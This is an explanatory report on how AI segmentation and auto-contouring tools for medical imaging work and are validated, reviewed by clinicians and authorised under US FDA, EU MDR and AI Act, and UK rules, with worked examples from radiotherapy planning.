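# Requirements for AI segmentation tools in medical imaging: authorisation, validation and human review

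## What segmentation tools do and who checks them

Segmentation means marking which parts of a medical scan belong to a given structure, such as an organ or a tumour. A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices made up of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, and a segmentation assigns each voxel to a structure or to none. Clinicians have long drawn the outlines of these structures, called contours, by hand, slice by slice. AI segmentation tools produce a first version of the contours automatically, and hospitals use the result to plan radiotherapy, measure organs and tumours, and prepare operations. These tools count as medical devices in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, so manufacturers have to satisfy device regulation before selling them for patient care, and hospitals have their own duties when using them.

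### From scan to treatment

A man with prostate cancer may be treated with external beam radiotherapy, in which a machine outside the body directs ionising radiation at the tumour. England recorded 24,065 radiotherapy episodes for prostate cancer in the year to March 2022, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023). NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to use.

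After the patient has a planning CT scan, contouring software outlines his bladder, rectum and other organs at risk, the healthy organs whose radiation dose the plan has to limit. Some tools also outline the target volume, the region the doctors want to treat, including the tumour and any margin around it. PV-iCurve Pro, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in November 2026, contours over 200 structures on CT (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Automated CT Contouring Software for Radiation Therapy Planning*). It starts when the images arrive and sends the contours to the planning system.

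A clinician then scrolls through the slices, corrects the contours and approves them. Planning software searches for a set of beams that gives the target its prescribed dose and keeps each organ under its dose limit. Once the team has approved the plan, the machine delivers the treatment over a series of sessions.

The planning software calculates each organ's dose from the voxels inside that organ's contour, so an error in the contour carries over into the plan. If the contour of the rectum stops a few millimetres short of the wall facing the prostate, the software doesn't count the missing strip as rectum. That strip can then receive a high dose while the rectal dose on the screen still looks acceptable. If the contour instead extends into the prostate, the software limits the dose to tissue that needs it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy*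 (2024) describes both harms: more toxicity when an organ outline is too small, and an unnecessary compromise in the target's dose when it is too large. When the target itself is outlined, drawing it too small leaves cancer underdosed, and drawing it too large exposes healthy tissue.

How much a segmentation error matters depends on where it is. The dose may fall steeply near the edge of the target, so an error of a few millimetres there can determine whether an organ stays within its dose limit. A larger, more obvious error far from any steep dose gradient may make no difference to the patient.

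The French nuclear safety authority describes a case in which an outlining error reached the patient in ASN's *Irradiation fortuite à distance du volume cible suite à un dysfonctionnement* (2020). While outlining the target for a treatment of the nasopharynx, someone accidentally clicked in the wrong place and added a stray 0.7-cubic-centimetre piece near the collarbone. That spot received 68 of the prescribed 70 gray, the unit of absorbed dose. The error came to light only after session 34 of 35, because the patient had noticed a burning red patch. Staff had skipped some checks under the strain of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the other checks missed the stray volume because it was so small and so far from the treated region. No AI was involved, but a stray voxel from a contouring program would enter the plan in the same way.

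Nobody has a good figure for how often contour errors get that far. The UK Health Security Agency collects voluntary reports of radiotherapy events. In its *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 49*, 94 of the 4,277 reports from December 2025 to March 2026 concerned the delineation of targets or organs at risk. The count does not separate software contours from manual ones, and it excludes errors that departments did not notice or report.

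### When the output is a number

Other tools use the outline to calculate a measurement. Heart software, for example, outlines the left ventricle when it is fullest and when it is emptiest, then finds each volume by multiplying the number of voxels by the volume of one voxel. The ejection fraction, a standard measure of pumping, is the difference between the two volumes divided by the larger. With volumes of 150 and 60 millilitres, it is 60%. If the software overestimates the smaller volume by 10 millilitres, the ejection fraction drops to 53%. Such an error can harm the patient only indirectly, if a doctor starts, changes or withholds treatment because of the number.

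Which errors matter depends on how the outline is used. An outline shifted sideways by five millimetres still gives the correct volume, but a radiotherapy plan built on it could be dangerous. Follow-up scans also require consistency between visits. For a round tumour 20 millimetres across, an outline one millimetre too wide all the way round inflates the volume by a third. If the software makes the same error at every visit, the comparison between visits remains mostly accurate. Growth from 20 to 22 millimetres is a 33% increase in volume, and the software would report 30%. But if it outlines the first scan exactly and the second one a millimetre too wide all the way round, an unchanged tumour appears to have grown by a third.

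Consistency therefore needs its own test. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the FDA says that devices estimating defined measurements may need a precision study. This tests repeatability, which is whether the result stays the same under the same conditions, and reproducibility, which is whether it holds when conditions such as the scanner or operator change. Consistency matters for products already on the market. Diagnostic Imaging, the trade outlet that carried Hall's report, also described a tool cleared in November 2026 that compares brain aneurysms between scans to assess change over time.

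### How the software learns to draw

Most current tools use deep learning. A developer gathers many scans on which experts have assigned each voxel to a structure. The model, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, gives every voxel in a scan a score for each possible label, such as bladder, rectum or neither. A training program compares the scores with the experts' labels and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the mismatch. After many rounds, the developer freezes the values, and the model can label scans that no expert has marked. The review *Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning* reports that most of the commercial programs it lists use a form of U-Net, a network design that condenses the image to capture its overall layout and then restores the fine detail.

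Such a model learns patterns from its training scans, and its performance on a new scan depends on how closely that scan resembles them. Differences between patients are one source of mismatch. For example, some doctors inject a gel between the prostate and rectum to push them apart before treatment. A model trained on men without the gel draws a visibly worse contour where the prostate and rectum meet in a man who has it, according to *Extensive upfront validation and testing are needed prior to the clinical implementation* (Roper, Lin and Rong, 2022), a published debate between two medical physicists. Children, very large or very small patients, metal implants and earlier surgery raise the same problem. So do differences in the scanner and its settings, and the Royal College of Radiologists advises against applying a model trained on CT scans to MRI scans.

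Contouring rules vary by treatment, which is easy to overlook. UK clinicians outline the heart alone for conventional radiotherapy of the oesophagus, but the heart and pulmonary artery together for high-precision radiotherapy of the lung. A model can reproduce the rule behind its training labels perfectly and still outline the wrong structure for the treatment being planned. The dose limit is then wrong for that outline too, because researchers derived it from a particular definition of the organ.

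Older atlas-based software relies on a stored set of 20 or more scans outlined by experts instead of learning in this way. It warps a stored scan until its anatomy lines up with the new patient's, then applies the same warp to the stored contours. This works well for organs that vary little between people. In a comparison on 70 liver-cancer patients, *Comparative clinical evaluation of atlas and deep-learning-based auto-segmentation of organ structures* reports that the atlas method reached an average Dice coefficient (a measure of overlap, where 1 means identical outlines) of 0.93 for the liver but only 0.60 for the stomach, which changes shape with every meal.

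*Clinical evaluation of deep learning and atlas‐based auto‐segmentation for critical organs* (Gibbons, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) notes that atlas contours often need significant manual editing. Deep learning has since matched or beaten the atlas at nearly every treatment site. It is also faster, though the headline times somewhat overstate the saving. *A comparative study of auto-contouring softwares in delineation of organs at risk* puts the time to outline one patient's chest and abdominal organs at about an hour and a half by hand, five minutes by atlas and 40 seconds by deep learning. But it also cites earlier work in which the median saving on a 20-minute manual job was only 7.8 minutes with an atlas and 10 with deep learning, presumably because somebody still had to correct the contours.

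### The four checks

Manufacturers first test the finished model on scans kept out of training and compare its output with expert annotations. This validation can show that a tool outlines a particular organ poorly in general or, given enough cases, that it performs worse for one sex or one make of scanner. A model can also rely on quirks of the hospitals that supplied its training scans, and testing at those same hospitals would hide the fault. The FDA therefore generally wants test data from other sites, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The manufacturer is responsible for this evidence and for the device itself.

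A regulator, or in the EU an independent organisation called a notified body, then assesses the evidence. The reviewers work largely from the manufacturer's documents. They can spot a claim that goes further than the tests support, poor results for one group of patients that are masked in the average, or a model that its developers adjusted after seeing the test results. They will probably miss any flaw that the tests didn't cover. The reviewers are responsible for the decision to allow the device on to the market, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the device afterwards.

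Commissioning is the clinic's own testing before clinical use. It tests how the tool performs with the hospital's own scanners, patients and contouring habits, which neither of these checks covers. A team of oncologists, physicists, radiographers and others runs the tool on local scans. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends at least 20 cases per clinical protocol, including some with unusual anatomy. The department is responsible for the outcome, which includes a written scope of use listing the structures, scan types and patients for which staff may and may not rely on the tool.

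A test on 20 patients will expose a tool that follows a different contouring rule or consistently handles an organ badly, but it can easily miss rare failures. If a tool fails badly in one patient in a hundred, a test of this size has an 18% chance of including at least one such failure. A clinic would need to test about 300 patients to raise that chance to 95%.

Roper and Lin disagree about what follows from this. Roper's department ran more than 400 test cases through several commercial products. In one case, the software labelled the lumbar spine as bladder on a clean scan of unremarkable anatomy. In others, it drew the spinal cord well except for a gap close to the tumour, where an overdose could go unseen. Roper argues that a handful of test cases might have shown neither error, and staff would then have trusted the tool too much. Lin replies that nobody knows how many cases a clinic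 would have to sample blindly to find such errors, and that a reviewer who scrolls through the contours would catch both. Lin adds that simple scripts could help too, since one that checks the distance between the bladder and other organs would flag the misplaced bladder, and one that checks the cord's contour for continuity would flag the gap. Lin is right about these two errors, and the arithmetic supports the doubt about sampling. But Lin relies almost entirely on the person reviewing each case to catch rare failures, and Roper objects that people make mistakes.

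The last check is human review, in which that person inspects, corrects and approves every contour for every patient. It is the only check on the contours drawn for the man with prostate cancer. The Royal College of Radiologists considers it the only method able to detect one-off failures, and the professional who approves the contours is ultimately responsible for their use. Reviewers can in principle catch any visible error, but auto-contours tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which makes some errors hard to see. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong.

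The review step can introduce errors too. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* describes a risk analysis of one automated contouring and planning tool. Nealon and colleagues identified 290 ways the process could fail, and the largest group involved editing, reviewing and uploading contours. According to *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, several studies have found that user error remains a major failure mode even when software does most of the planning.

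### The tool alone and the tool with its reviewer

Performance can therefore mean two things. Standalone performance is how well the software's output scores before anyone edits it. Combined performance is how good the result is after the intended user has worked with the tool. The FDA frames combined performance as a comparison, asking whether the user does at least as well with the device as alone or with another device.

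A segmentation tool can score better than a rival when tested alone and still give worse results once people review its output. In an invented example, one tool makes a serious error in 10 patients out of 100, but the errors are nearly always glaring and reviewers catch nine of them, so one reaches treatment. A second tool makes only four serious errors, but they look like plausible anatomy and reviewers catch half, so two reach treatment. Testing the software alone therefore cannot settle how safe its use will be. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), calls for assessment of "the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation". If the user of a measurement tool reads off the number and never corrects the outline, standalone and combined performance are much closer,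 and the standalone score matters more.

### Law, guidance and professional advice

Only some of the documents that set out these checks are law. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA power over software only if it meets the Act's definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Clinics also have legal duties. The UK's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R) govern the use of radiation on patients. In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) enforces them by inspecting services and reviewing the notifications that services must send after significant accidental or unintended exposures, as its *IR(ME)R annual report 2024/25* (2025) describes.

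Regulators also publish guidance on how to comply with the law. The law firm Knobbe quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The verbs usually distinguish legal requirements from recommendations. In the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, manufacturers "must" report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, because regulations require it, but "should" have a plan to monitor performance after sale. Ignoring a "should" does not in itself break the law, but the manufacturer can expect to have to justify its choice. The IMDRF principles carry even less force than FDA guidance, and the forum describes them as a call to action.

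Professional guidance, such as that of the Royal College of Radiologists, describes what clinicians' peers regard as good practice. The college's wording can mislead, since it lists "mandatory" commissioning requirements under a heading that calls them suggested. Some of its advice restates legal duties under IR(ME)R, and a department that departed from the rest would probably have to justify this after an accident. NICE does not fit neatly into any of these categories. In September 2023 it approved auto-contouring products from nine providers for the NHS, on condition that a healthcare professional reviews the contours before clinical use.

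The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency put the final version among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

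## Getting authorisation in the United States

A segmentation tool's route to the US market depends on its intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the tool is for, which patients and images it is meant for, and who will use it. If a company sold the same neural network as a contouring aid for radiotherapy or as a tumour detector, the FDA would apply a different regulation to each use and expect different evidence.

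### Classes, codes and predicates

US law sorts medical devices into three classes (Federal Register, 2025). Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the FDA, truthful labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which can include performance standards, guidelines or surveillance after sale. Class III is for devices that support life, matter greatly to health or may carry an unreasonable risk, and for which the FDA doesn't know enough to write adequate controls. They need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

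Contouring software is a class II device under the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 892.2050), in a section that covers systems for managing and processing medical images and mentions segmentation among their functions. The FDA also gives each group of similar products a three-letter code. Radiotherapy contouring has the code QKB, "radiological image processing software for radiation therapy", which appears in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2024) record for Limbus Contour. Other automated image-processing software under the same regulation has the code QIH. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists this code for Lower Limb AI, which was cleared in August 2026. Manufacturers can use the codes to look for comparable products, but neither code sets a standard of accuracy.

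Before selling a class II device, a manufacturer generally has to submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires it. In it, the manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The FDA first decides whether the two have the same intended use. If they do, it compares their technology. Differences are acceptable if they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a non-AI device on the same conditions, so a deep-learning tool could in principle rely on an atlas-based predicate.

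If no suitable predicate exists, the device automatically falls into class III by law, however low its risk. The manufacturer can request De Novo classification into class I or II. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, with special controls where needed. Later products of that type can use the first one as a predicate and follow the 510(k) route.

Caption Health submitted a De Novo request in September 2022 for software that calculates the heart's ejection fraction, and the FDA granted it in February 2023. The new regulation, 21 CFR 892.2055, was codified only in June 2026, through the Federal Register order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). It covers machine-learning software that produces measurements from radiological images and for which the manufacturer has planned some modifications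 in advance. Segmentation is one possible supporting function. A tool that outlines the heart to take measurements can therefore come under a different regulation from one that outlines it for radiotherapy planning.

### Where segmentation ends and detection begins

Varian's AI Contouring comes very close to the line between outlining a tumour and finding one. The FDA cleared it on 10 July 2026 under the number K261306, 81 days after receiving the submission. The clearance letter and the company's summary, both published by the FDA (2026), describe software that takes a CT or MRI scan from Varian's planning system and returns outlines of the structures the clinic has chosen in a template. It has no editing tools, so clinicians review and correct the outlines in other software.

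The predicate, AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, also contours structures on CT and MRI scans for radiotherapy. Its indications for use, which set out in detail what the device is for, included a sentence ruling out the automatic detection or contouring of lesions. AI Contouring's indications omit that sentence and add "known (diagnosed) brain metastases", tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body.

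The words in brackets limit the product to segmentation. A doctor has already found and diagnosed the metastases, and the software only has to outline them. If it misses one, the doctor can notice that a known tumour has no outline. If detection software misses a tumour, the doctor may not know it exists and could take the unmarked scan as reassurance.

As a computing task, outlining metastases is much less distinct from detecting them. Varian's summary describes the input as a stream of voxels, so the model presumably has to locate a metastasis before it can outline it. It can also outline one that nobody has diagnosed. The FDA file excludes diagnostic use and directs a physician or radiologist to review any additional metastases the software finds.

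Contouring and detection claims need different tests. For contouring, the manufacturer can measure how closely the software's outlines of metastases match existing outlines by experts. For detection, the manufacturer has to count the tumours the software misses and the healthy spots it marks by mistake. The manufacturer may also have to run a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several clinicians read the same scans with and without the software.

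The difference matters because the metastases in AI Contouring's training data all measured at least 2 millimetres in each dimension, lay within the brain tissue and were not next to the site of earlier surgery, and the scans were taken before radiotherapy. If the software fails to outline a tumour beside an old surgical cavity, a doctor who already knows about the tumour can draw it by hand, but one who has come to rely on the software as an extra check for tumours may never look there. The wording of the indications cannot prevent that habit, which is a matter for training and supervision in the clinic.

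In its summary, Varian described the intended uses of the two products as "similar", because both contour structures on CT and MRI for radiotherapy planning, and presented the metastases as an addition. Varian also cited a third product, syngo.via RT Image Suite, as a reference device (not a predicate) to support its choice of accuracy measures and statistical methods. The FDA accepted the argument for equivalence but gave no reasons in its letter.

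Whether extending a tool's list of structures gives it a new intended use is a matter of judgement. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a work plan from FDA's device centre, lists guidance on general and specific intended use among the topics "under construction". AI Contouring can itself become a predicate, so the next company that wants its tool to contour known brain metastases has an easier comparison to make.

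### The petition to exempt detection software

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading chest X-rays and brain CT scans, asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from the 510(k) requirement. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that already had clearance for a related product would no longer have needed a new clearance for each addition. In exchange, it would have had to monitor the software after sale, publish information about it and train users. Existing special controls and quality requirements would still have applied.

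The petition concerned four device types, none of which is the type that covers contouring software.

| Regulation (21 CFR) | Device type | What the software is for | In the petition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2050 | Medical image management and processing system | Processing images, including radiotherapy contouring | No |
| 892.2055 | Machine-learning quantitative imaging software with a change control plan | Producing measurements, sometimes by way of segmentation | No |
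| 892.2060 | Diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer | Assessing a finding that the user has identified | Yes |
| 892.2070 | Medical image analyser | Pointing out possible abnormalities | Yes |
| 892.2080 | Triage and notification software | Alerting clinicians to scans that may be urgent | Yes |
| 892.2090 | Detection and diagnosis software | Finding possible lesions and assessing them | Yes |

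Harrison.ai argued that the existing process keeps useful software from American patients. *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports the company's complaint that manufacturers often cut their products down to a few narrow tasks for the US market. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company describes systems that check a scan for more than 100 findings at once, and says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. These figures support the case for more AI, but they don't show that an earlier clearance can safely replace review of the next product.

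The FDA rejected that substitution in a letter of 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the agency, a company with a clearance may not be proficient in the processes behind the cleared device, let alone those that a different device would need. Testing whether software finds lesions also requires different methods from testing whether it scores a lesion that the user has pointed out. The petition would have let manufacturers decide how much monitoring each product's risk called for, but it gave the FDA no way to evaluate their individual plans.

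Harrison.ai and the FDA also disagreed about whether users would notice when an update made the software worse. When deciding on exemptions, the FDA considers whether users can readily detect harmful changes, by eye or through routine testing, before they injure anyone. Harrison.ai said that radiologists could, since they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition is often unknown at that point. For example, a doctor reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

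The FDA looked at all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software, and found that it had put every one on hold during review, in each case partly because of deficient performance tests or results. Many came from companies with earlier authorisations, so the FDA concludes that experience doesn't guarantee adequate evidence. Harrison.ai cites the same statistic to argue that the FDA's expectations are at fault, and favours accepting tests of the software alone in place of multi-reader studies, along with more data from other countries. The statistic doesn't show whether the FDA asks for too much, because a hold doesn't show whether the missing evidence would have made any difference to patients. But it counts against the petition's proposal, which treated an earlier clearance as a sign of competence.

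A final order followed on 17 September 2026. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), all four types still need a 510(k) because neither the petition nor the public comments showed that review was unnecessary for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

The order did not change the rules for contouring software, which still needs a 510(k). A maker of contouring software that filed a similar petition would have a stronger argument on visible changes than Harrison.ai had, because a reviewer can compare an outline with the anatomy on the same scan without a biopsy. Smooth, plausible errors would remain a problem, however. The FDA's argument about track records would still apply in full, because building a good liver model does not show that a company can gather the right scans and annotations for brain metastases.

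### What goes into the submission

No regulation lists the AI-specific evidence that manufacturers must supply for a contouring tool under 892.2050. The FDA draft guidance of January 2025 gives the most complete account, but it only makes recommendations. For measurement tools under 892.2055, special controls require some of the same evidence.

| Part of the file | Recommended in the draft guidance | Required by 892.2055 |
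|---|---|---|
| Data | How the developer collected, processed and annotated the scans, whom they represent, and how it kept test data separate | A detailed description of the training data, annotation methods and important patient groups; independent test data |
| Performance validation | The study plan and results, overall and for relevant groups, with measures of uncertainty | Test protocols and results on objective measures; enough cases in important groups to give confidence intervals |
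| Usability | Evidence that the intended users can operate the device safely and understand its output | No separate usability study |
| Labelling | How the device uses AI, its inputs and outputs, its performance and its known limitations | Validated population, users, compatible scanners, performance, and situations in which the device may fail |
| Monitoring | How the manufacturer will detect and respond to changes in performance after sale | No general monitoring plan; rules for documenting planned modifications |

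The draft also covers the device description, risk assessment, model design and training, and cybersecurity. It includes an example model card, which is a short public summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. For a segmentation tool, the data section has to explain who drew the reference annotations and how, since every accuracy score depends on them.

Differences between the columns can affect whether a product's testing is adequate. According to its summary for AI Contouring, Varian did not separately analyse CT scans with and without contrast dye, or brain metastases on MRI scanners of different field strengths, because too few patients were available. The FDA still cleared the product. A measurement tool under 892.2055 must be tested on enough cases from each important group, including groups that differ in how the scanner acquired the image, for the manufacturer to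 estimate performance in that group. With gaps like Varian's, such a tool could have breached its special controls.

A company that leaves out recommended evidence still risks a delay, because FDA reviewers can put a submission on hold and ask for more.

The guidance is still not final. The FDA's plan for the 2026 fiscal year put the final version on its B-list, the second tier of priorities, but the agency had not published it when the fiscal year ended in September.

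### Changing a model after clearance

A manufacturer that retrains a cleared model may have to submit another 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this by agreeing the change with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

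Suppose a company's rectum model performs poorly in men who have had gel injected between the prostate and rectum. The company expects to collect more scans of such men, and wants to be able to improve the model after clearance. The process could run as follows:

1. The company describes the modification. It will retrain the rectum model with additional scans of men who have the gel. The other organ models, the type of scan and the intended use will stay the same.
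2. It writes the protocol. This sets out how it will select and annotate the new scans, which ones it will keep for testing, and what pass marks the new version must meet. The company might require better contours in men with the gel and no loss of accuracy in men without it. The protocol also covers the release of the update and the notice to hospitals.
3. It assesses the impact. Retraining could improve the boundary in men with the gel but shift it in everyone else, or make the rectum overlap with the prostate that a separate model has drawn. The company explains how its tests would reveal each problem.
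4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing submission. If it is satisfied, it authorises the plan along with the device.
5. When the scans are ready, the company retrains the model and follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company documents the results and releases it without another 510(k). If it fails, hospitals keep the old version.

The plan doesn't include adding a model for prostate tumours or adapting the rectum model to MRI, so the company would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether either change needed a new 510(k).

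This arrangement lets improvements reach hospitals sooner, but the FDA has to judge the protocol before the new model exists. If the protocol's test set contains no patients with hip implants, for example, each new version could pass while performing worse on them. These plans are optional, and the FDA record for Limbus Contour, cleared in October 2024, shows no authorised plan.

Under 892.2055, a change control plan is part of the device type. The Federal Register order requires the labelling to state that the device has a plan, describe the changes made under it, give a version history and explain how users will learn of modifications. The FDA also suggested to Harrison.ai that change control plans could achieve some of the company's aims. The company answers in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the plans don't address its main complaint. It has a point, since a plan doesn't lower the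 standard of evidence for getting a broad product authorised.

Every change also comes under the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect in February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Even if a change needs no FDA review, the manufacturer must review and approve it and record it in the device's file. Manufacturers must also control their design process, deal with products that don't meet specifications, and correct and prevent the causes of faults. If several hospitals reported that an update had started to cut off the top of the bladder, the manufacturer would have to investigate the cause and act on it, not just repair the affected contours.

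### What clearance does not establish

Clearance allows a company to market a device for the stated indications because the FDA has found it substantially equivalent to a predicate. In its letter to Varian, the FDA warns that it has not determined whether the device complies with the Act's other requirements, or with laws that other federal agencies administer. The company remains responsible for labelling, reporting adverse events and running its quality system. It may not present the clearance as official approval of the product, because US rules treat that as misleading.

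The comparison with a predicate also limits what a buyer can infer from clearance. If the predicate outlines a small organ poorly, a new tool can do the same and still be found equivalent. The 510(k) route doesn't generally require a contouring company to show that its tool reduces patients' side effects or saves clinicians time.

A tool with a broad indication may not work equally well for every patient the indication covers. Varian's summary places no restrictions on the patient population for AI Contouring, though it says that contouring works best in adults. Relatively few of the patients in the tool's CT training and test data were under 50, and the summary suggests that clinicians may need to review contours in this age group more carefully. The indications for use do not limit the pelvic MRI models to men, but these models were trained only on scans of men who had not had their prostate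 removed.

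## Getting authorisation in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a contouring tool has to show that the tool itself meets the safety and performance requirements of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/745). It doesn't need a predicate. For nearly every tool, a notified body must agree before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell it. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that national authorities designate and supervise, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. From August 2028, many tools will also have to comply with the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The United Kingdom accepts the CE mark while it rewrites its own rules.

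### From intended purpose to risk class

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities that issues guidance on the regulation, adds two tests in MDCG 2019-11. The software must do more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. A contouring tool passes both tests because it creates new information from a scan and staff use it to plan one person's treatment. The same neural network would not be a medical device if it were sold only for research on anonymised scans.

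Rule 11 in the MDR's Annex VIII then sets the risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions starts in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. The class depends on the possible harm from decisions because software of this kind can injure a patient only when somebody acts on a wrong output, so the complexity of the algorithm is a poor guide to the danger.

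If a tool draws the rectum too small, the patient may develop bleeding or need an operation, which points to class IIb. If the tool leaves a gap in the spinal cord contour, the resulting overdose could paralyse the patient, and a literal reading of Rule 11 points to class III. The MDCG guidance allows a less strict reading, in which the class also depends on how much the information matters to the decision.

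| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Cancer that needs radiotherapy can easily be described as critical. A manufacturer can argue for class IIb on the grounds that its contours drive the treatment plan but do not determine it, because a clinician corrects them first. Class IIa is harder to defend, since the planning software calculates each organ's dose directly from the contour. If the manufacturer intended the contours to go into the plan unedited, it would struggle to avoid class III. Under Rule 11, human review therefore affects the class only as part of the intended purpose.

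The same reasoning applies to measurements. Cardiologists use an ejection fraction of 35% or less as one criterion for implanting a defibrillator, so a wrong measurement could lead to an unnecessary operation or leave a patient without a device they need. A tool that measures the heart only to describe it in a routine report has a weaker link to harm.

### What the notified body checks

For class IIa and IIb devices, the notified body usually audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines technical documentation for a sample of its products. The sample must include at least one device from each category in class IIa and from each generic device group in class IIb. A company with a single contouring product can therefore expect the notified body to read its validation report, but one with several similar products may obtain a certificate that covers a tool whose documentation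 the body has not yet examined. The body examines the documentation for every class III device. It also audits the manufacturer at least once a year, and certificates last for up to five years.

Hospitals see much less of this evidence than they do in the United States. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices. A hospital considering a class IIb contouring tool therefore has no public summary like the one the FDA published for Varian's product, and has to ask the manufacturer for the test results and which patient groups they did not include.

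The file must include a clinical evaluation, which shows that the device achieves its intended purpose safely and benefits patients. In MDCG 2020-1, the coordination group divides this into three parts for software:

1. Valid clinical association is the link between the output and the patient's condition or physiological state. For a rectum contour, the manufacturer can cite studies that relate dose in the rectum to later bleeding, along with published contouring guidelines. The argument holds only if the model and the studies use the same definition of the rectum.
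2. Technical performance is the software's ability to produce the intended output accurately and reliably from the scan. The manufacturer might compare contours with expert annotations, repeat the test on several makes of scanner, and check that the same scan always gives the same result.
3. Clinical performance is the software's ability to produce clinically relevant output for the intended patients and users. The manufacturer might ask clinicians who had no part in developing the tool to correct its contours, then check whether the results are suitable for treatment planning.

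A tool can succeed on the first two parts and fail on the third. Its rectum contours might overlap well with the experts' on average but miss the wall next to the prostate, where the dose changes most steeply. The first part is easy for a familiar measurement such as ejection fraction, which cardiologists have used for decades. A company with a new risk score based on heart shape would have to show that the score was clinically meaningful before its accuracy mattered. The MDR also requires manufacturers of measuring devices to state their limits of accuracy.

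This doesn't always require a new clinical trial. The manufacturer can use existing scans and published studies if it can justify them, and the notified body decides whether they are enough. The manufacturer can also use clinical data from an equivalent device, but this is harder than relying on a predicate for 510(k) clearance. The two devices need similar software algorithms, and the manufacturer needs sufficient access to the other device's data, but few companies would give a competitor the details of a neural network.

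### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws in Section A of Annex I, and if that law requires a third party to assess the product. The MDR is one of those laws, and a notified body is a third party. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that most AI-enabled medical devices are therefore automatically high-risk, though some class I devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not be. No one judges the algorithm separately, so Rule 11 in effect decides whether a contouring tool comes under the high-risk rules.

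*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the European Union's definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or efficiency no longer counts. This exclusion doesn't help makers of contouring software sold on its own, because the software is itself the product rather than a component. A contouring module inside a larger planning system would still be a safety component if its failure endangered health.

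For the manufacturer, the high-risk duties overlap considerably with the MDR. They include risk management, technical documentation, a quality management system, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. Others are more specific to AI:

- Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and the manufacturer must look for biases likely to harm people. A company that trained its pelvic model on few men under 50 would have to consider whether this was adequate for the patients it meant to serve.
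- The system must automatically log events during use, which could help a hospital work out which version of a model drew a faulty contour.
- The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the measures behind it.
- The design must allow for human oversight.

Hospitals acquire duties too. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Hospitals that use AI of any risk class must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, although the July 2026 amendments clarify that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

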